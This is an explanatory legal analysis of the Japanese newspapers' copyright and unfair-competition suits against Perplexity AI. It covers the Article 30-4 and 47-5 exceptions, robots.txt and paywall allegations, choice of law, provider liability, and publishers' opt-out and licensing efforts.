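Perplexity told Yomiuri that it was "deeply sorry for the misunderstanding", was working to understand the claims, and wanted publishers to benefit from new business models. This statement is not a legal defence. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use*, says that Perplexity disputes the Nikkei and Asahi claims but does not give the grounds. Both suits were still pending in September 2026. Published accounts do not mention a ruling on the merits, or either side or the court relying on Article 47-5. Ota and Sasaki mainly discuss Article 30-4.

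Other news organisations have objected but have not announced lawsuits. Mainichi, Sankei and the news agency Kyodo sent Perplexity letters of protest on 1 December 2025, and 48 of Kyodo's member companies issued a protest statement.

### What the allegations would test

Whether Article 30-4 covers the alleged storage depends partly on Perplexity's purpose. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe the service as generating answers that contain "all or part of the creative expression" of the articles. The subcommittee uses almost the same words to describe the RAG copying that Article 30-4 does not cover. If the newspapers prove that Perplexity intended to generate such answers, Perplexity would need the exception for preparatory use and would have to show that it was preparing to provide minor and incidental extracts. If Perplexity intended to output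 only facts, Article 30-4 remains available, and the newspapers would have to rely on its proviso about unreasonable harm.

The damages could vary greatly depending on whether Perplexity's storage of the articles was lawful. Yomiuri alleges that Perplexity acquired 119,467 articles, but the number whose sentences reached users may be much smaller. If the storage was lawful, Perplexity would owe copyright damages only for answers that reproduced too much of an article. If it was unlawful, Yomiuri could claim damages for every article, including those never quoted to a user.

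A court would judge from the answers whether the use was minor and incidental. But the newspapers must first show that an answer contains their creative expression, since "similar content" could mean only the same facts. The right of adaptation may help Nikkei and Asahi here, because it covers a rewriting that adds new expression but keeps the essential features of the original. Reproduction covers copies that add nothing creative, so a close summary is more likely to be an adaptation.

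The robots.txt allegation matters under both exceptions. Under Article 30-4, the newspapers would need to connect the block to a market for databases that they sell or plan to sell. Under Article 47-5, they could rely on the standard for internet search set by government order. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) states this standard broadly, saying that the minor-use rule does not apply where robots.txt forbids collection. But the standard concerns only blocks on collection for internet search, so the crawlers named in the newspapers' robots.txt files could matter.

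If Perplexity took an Asahi article from a partner's website, the relevant robots.txt file is the partner's. The association says that most major Japanese portals carrying newspaper articles have similar settings, but Asahi would need evidence about the partner's site.

Article 47-5 is the stricter exception for the subscriber-only articles because it has a consent rule for password-protected material. Article 30-4 has no such rule, and Ota and Sasaki read it as covering data analysis even of works obtained by bypassing a paywall. They add that the paywalled articles might still qualify for protection as restricted data under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, and that bypassing the paywall might break the law against unauthorised computer access.

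The newspapers base their false-attribution claim on a provision against false statements that damage a competitor's business reputation, and neither copyright exception is a defence to it. The court would have to decide whether Perplexity competes with the newspapers, and whether putting a newspaper's name under a wrong answer is a false statement about that newspaper. The further an answer departs from the article, the less likely it is to infringe copyright, but the more misleading the citation becomes. Dropping the citations to avoid this problem could breach the duty to name sources.

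Yomiuri's claim for lost advertising income might cover answers that copy no creative expression, but only if general tort law protects material that copyright law does not. Yomiuri won a case on that basis in 2005, when the Intellectual Property High Court held that a company had committed a tort by systematically reusing headlines from Yomiuri's website, although the headlines were not copyright works. The court awarded only about ¥240,000. In 2011 the Supreme Court took a narrower view in a case about a North Korean film that Japanese copyright law did not protect. It held that using such a work is not a tort unless the use harms some interest other than the exclusive exploitation that copyright law governs. Yomiuri would therefore need to show that free-riding on its reporting harms such an interest.

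### Which country's law applies

Perplexity is an American company, so the court must decide whether Japanese law governs before it can apply either exception. For an injunction, Japanese courts usually apply the law of the country where the copyright owner seeks protection, a rule they take from the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. For damages, they generally apply the law of the place where the harm occurred.

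Whether Japanese law applies is easier to decide for the AI services' answers. Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi complain of answers sent to users in Japan, and the subcommittee sees sending output to users there as a reason to apply Japanese law wherever the servers are.

It is less certain which country's law applies to the database, because the published accounts do not give the location where Perplexity kept the articles. If Perplexity collected and stored them in the United States, it could argue that American law governs the copying. The court would then have to consider fair use for the database and apply Article 47-5 to the answers.

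That might not help Perplexity. Ota and Sasaki cite a pre-publication report from May 2025 in which the US Copyright Office discussed RAG that summarizes or shortens works such as news articles. The office thought this use was less likely to be fair under the first factor, the purpose and character of the use. It also thought RAG output was more likely than other AI output to contain protected expression and replace the original in the market.

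### Is the user or the provider the infringer?

The subcommittee normally treats the person who uses an AI system to generate infringing output as the infringer. But Japanese courts have long been willing to treat a business as the one acting, even when its customers perform the physical act. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a bar was performing the songs its customers sang to a karaoke machine.

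The subcommittee applies the same approach to generative AI. A provider is more likely to be responsible if its system often produces infringing output, or if the provider knows that such output is likely and does nothing to prevent it. A provider that uses technical safeguards is less likely to be responsible, even if a user deliberately asks for a copy and gets one.

An AI search provider is in a weaker legal position than the provider of an image generator whose user describes the picture in detail. When someone asks why a town closed its hospital, the search provider's software chooses the article, and the user may not know that any exists. This fits Tamura's view that RAG is an exception to the user's normal responsibility.

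On 27 February 2026, Perplexity asked a New York court to dismiss claims by the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). It argued that any infringing output came from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", and it called the queries atypical and "litigation-driven". There is no public sign that it has made this argument in Tokyo.

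If it did, the evidence about prompts would matter, because a newspaper that got long extracts by asking ordinary questions about the news would have a much better case than one whose staff had to ask for an article paragraph by paragraph. The argument could at most cover pages the service fetches in response to a particular query, not articles that Perplexity stored before anyone asked a question.

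### Lost visits and free facts

The publishers argue that AI answers hurt them financially by replacing visits to their sites. In what the association calls "zero-click search," users are satisfied with the answer and never open the source. Publishers then lose advertising income and may find it harder to sell subscriptions, but they still have to pay for reporting. Yomiuri, for example, has about 2,500 reporters. The association warns that its members may have to cut back their reporting, and that AI could not make up for the resulting harm to the public's right to know.

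The association's legal position on RAG has been fairly consistent. In July 2024 it said that AI search services from companies such as Google and Microsoft probably infringed copyright because their responses often resembled the articles they used, according to *Japanese media say AI search infringes copyright, urge legal reform*, a Kyodo report in Kazinform. In its June 2025 statement it cited the General Understanding to argue that answers beyond minor use need permission. It also objected to newer products, including "deep research" tools that analyse large numbers of articles and platforms that let users republish collages of articles as websites.

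The opposing argument starts with the freedom to use facts. In the American case brought by Dow Jones, Perplexity has said that its search function relies on publicly available facts, which copyright does not protect. Newspapers use the same freedom when they follow up a rival's story in their own words. A defender of AI search could add that search needs broad copying, as the Copyright Division accepted when it defended Article 47-5. If every copy needed a licence, small publishers' pages might drop out of the results because nobody would bother to negotiate for them.

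The freedom to use facts protects Perplexity only to the extent that its answers are limited to facts. The publishers' evidence of lost visits does not by itself show infringement, because answers that only restate facts can also reduce visits to a newspaper's site. The association seems to recognise this, since it asks for measures that go beyond copyright and competition law.

### The Agency's checklist

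The Agency's *Checklist and Guidance* of July 2024 gives practical advice to both sides. The advice to developers and the advice to providers are both relevant to an AI search company, because it builds the database and runs the service. The guidance advises developers to check whether they are copying for an enjoyment purpose, take account of blocks such as robots.txt, and avoid collecting material from pirate sites. It advises both developers and providers to use technical measures to keep the system from producing output similar to existing works. For a RAG service, an obvious measure would be to limit the length of quotations, which would help keep extracts minor and make the provider less likely to be the infringer.

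The Agency advises copyright owners to control access, for example through robots.txt or passwords, and to consider offering their works as a database for analysis. An owner who finds a suspicious output should check for similarity and reliance before making a claim. For a newspaper, this means saving the article, the prompt, the full answer and the cited links, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

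### Refusing AI search

The association says that robots.txt often fails. It found AI answers citing members' articles even though the members had blocked collection. Publishers need a crawler's name to block it individually, but some companies do not disclose their crawlers' names, and others may buy data from third parties that collect it under undisclosed names.

Publishers cannot opt out of Google's AI search features and still appear in its ordinary search results. A newspaper that wants to keep its search traffic must therefore leave its site open to collection for internet search, and so gives up the block that the Article 47-5 standard recognises.

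On 20 April 2026 the association asked Google for a separate way to opt out of its two AI search features, AI Overview and AI Mode, according to MLex's *Japan newspaper association calls on Google to allow opt-out of news use* (2026). The association also suspects Google of abusing a dominant position under the Antimonopoly Law, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026). The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, began a survey on the issue in December 2025. Competition law could help publishers even if every AI answer contained only facts, because the complaint concerns the terms Google imposes on publishers.

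The association also wants copyright reform that would create a legal duty to respect publishers' refusals, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services*. For now, the government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 25 August 2026, its Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters published a code of principles on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI companies (National Diet Library, Current Awareness Portal, 2026).

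The association had supported the draft code in a presentation to the government's expert panel on 21 April. The draft favoured respecting paywalls and using crawlers that obey robots.txt, and it let copyright owners ask for information while preparing a lawsuit. That would address one of the publishers' main difficulties, not being able to see what a company has copied. But the association noted that the code carried no penalties and asked the government to legislate if influential foreign companies ignored it. It also wanted the code to state clearly that companies must disclose the stored "knowledge data" their RAG systems consult, as well as their training data.

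The panel also heard that some public comments called the draft stricter than foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act and too burdensome for business, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's (内閣官房) minutes of the same meeting. Others wanted the draft to say that companies must not use a website for RAG without permission if its owner objects. That would go well beyond the Copyright Act, under which an owner's objection alone does not remove a copyright exception.

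Publishers are meanwhile preparing to license articles that they cannot easily stop AI services from using. Asahi has joined SPUR, an international coalition of news organisations that is developing common licensing standards and ways to measure how much AI services use articles, according to the newsletter Publidia (2026). The association joined as a supporting member in October 2026. SPUR does not negotiate prices or licences for its members, so each newspaper still has to make its own agreement with each AI company.
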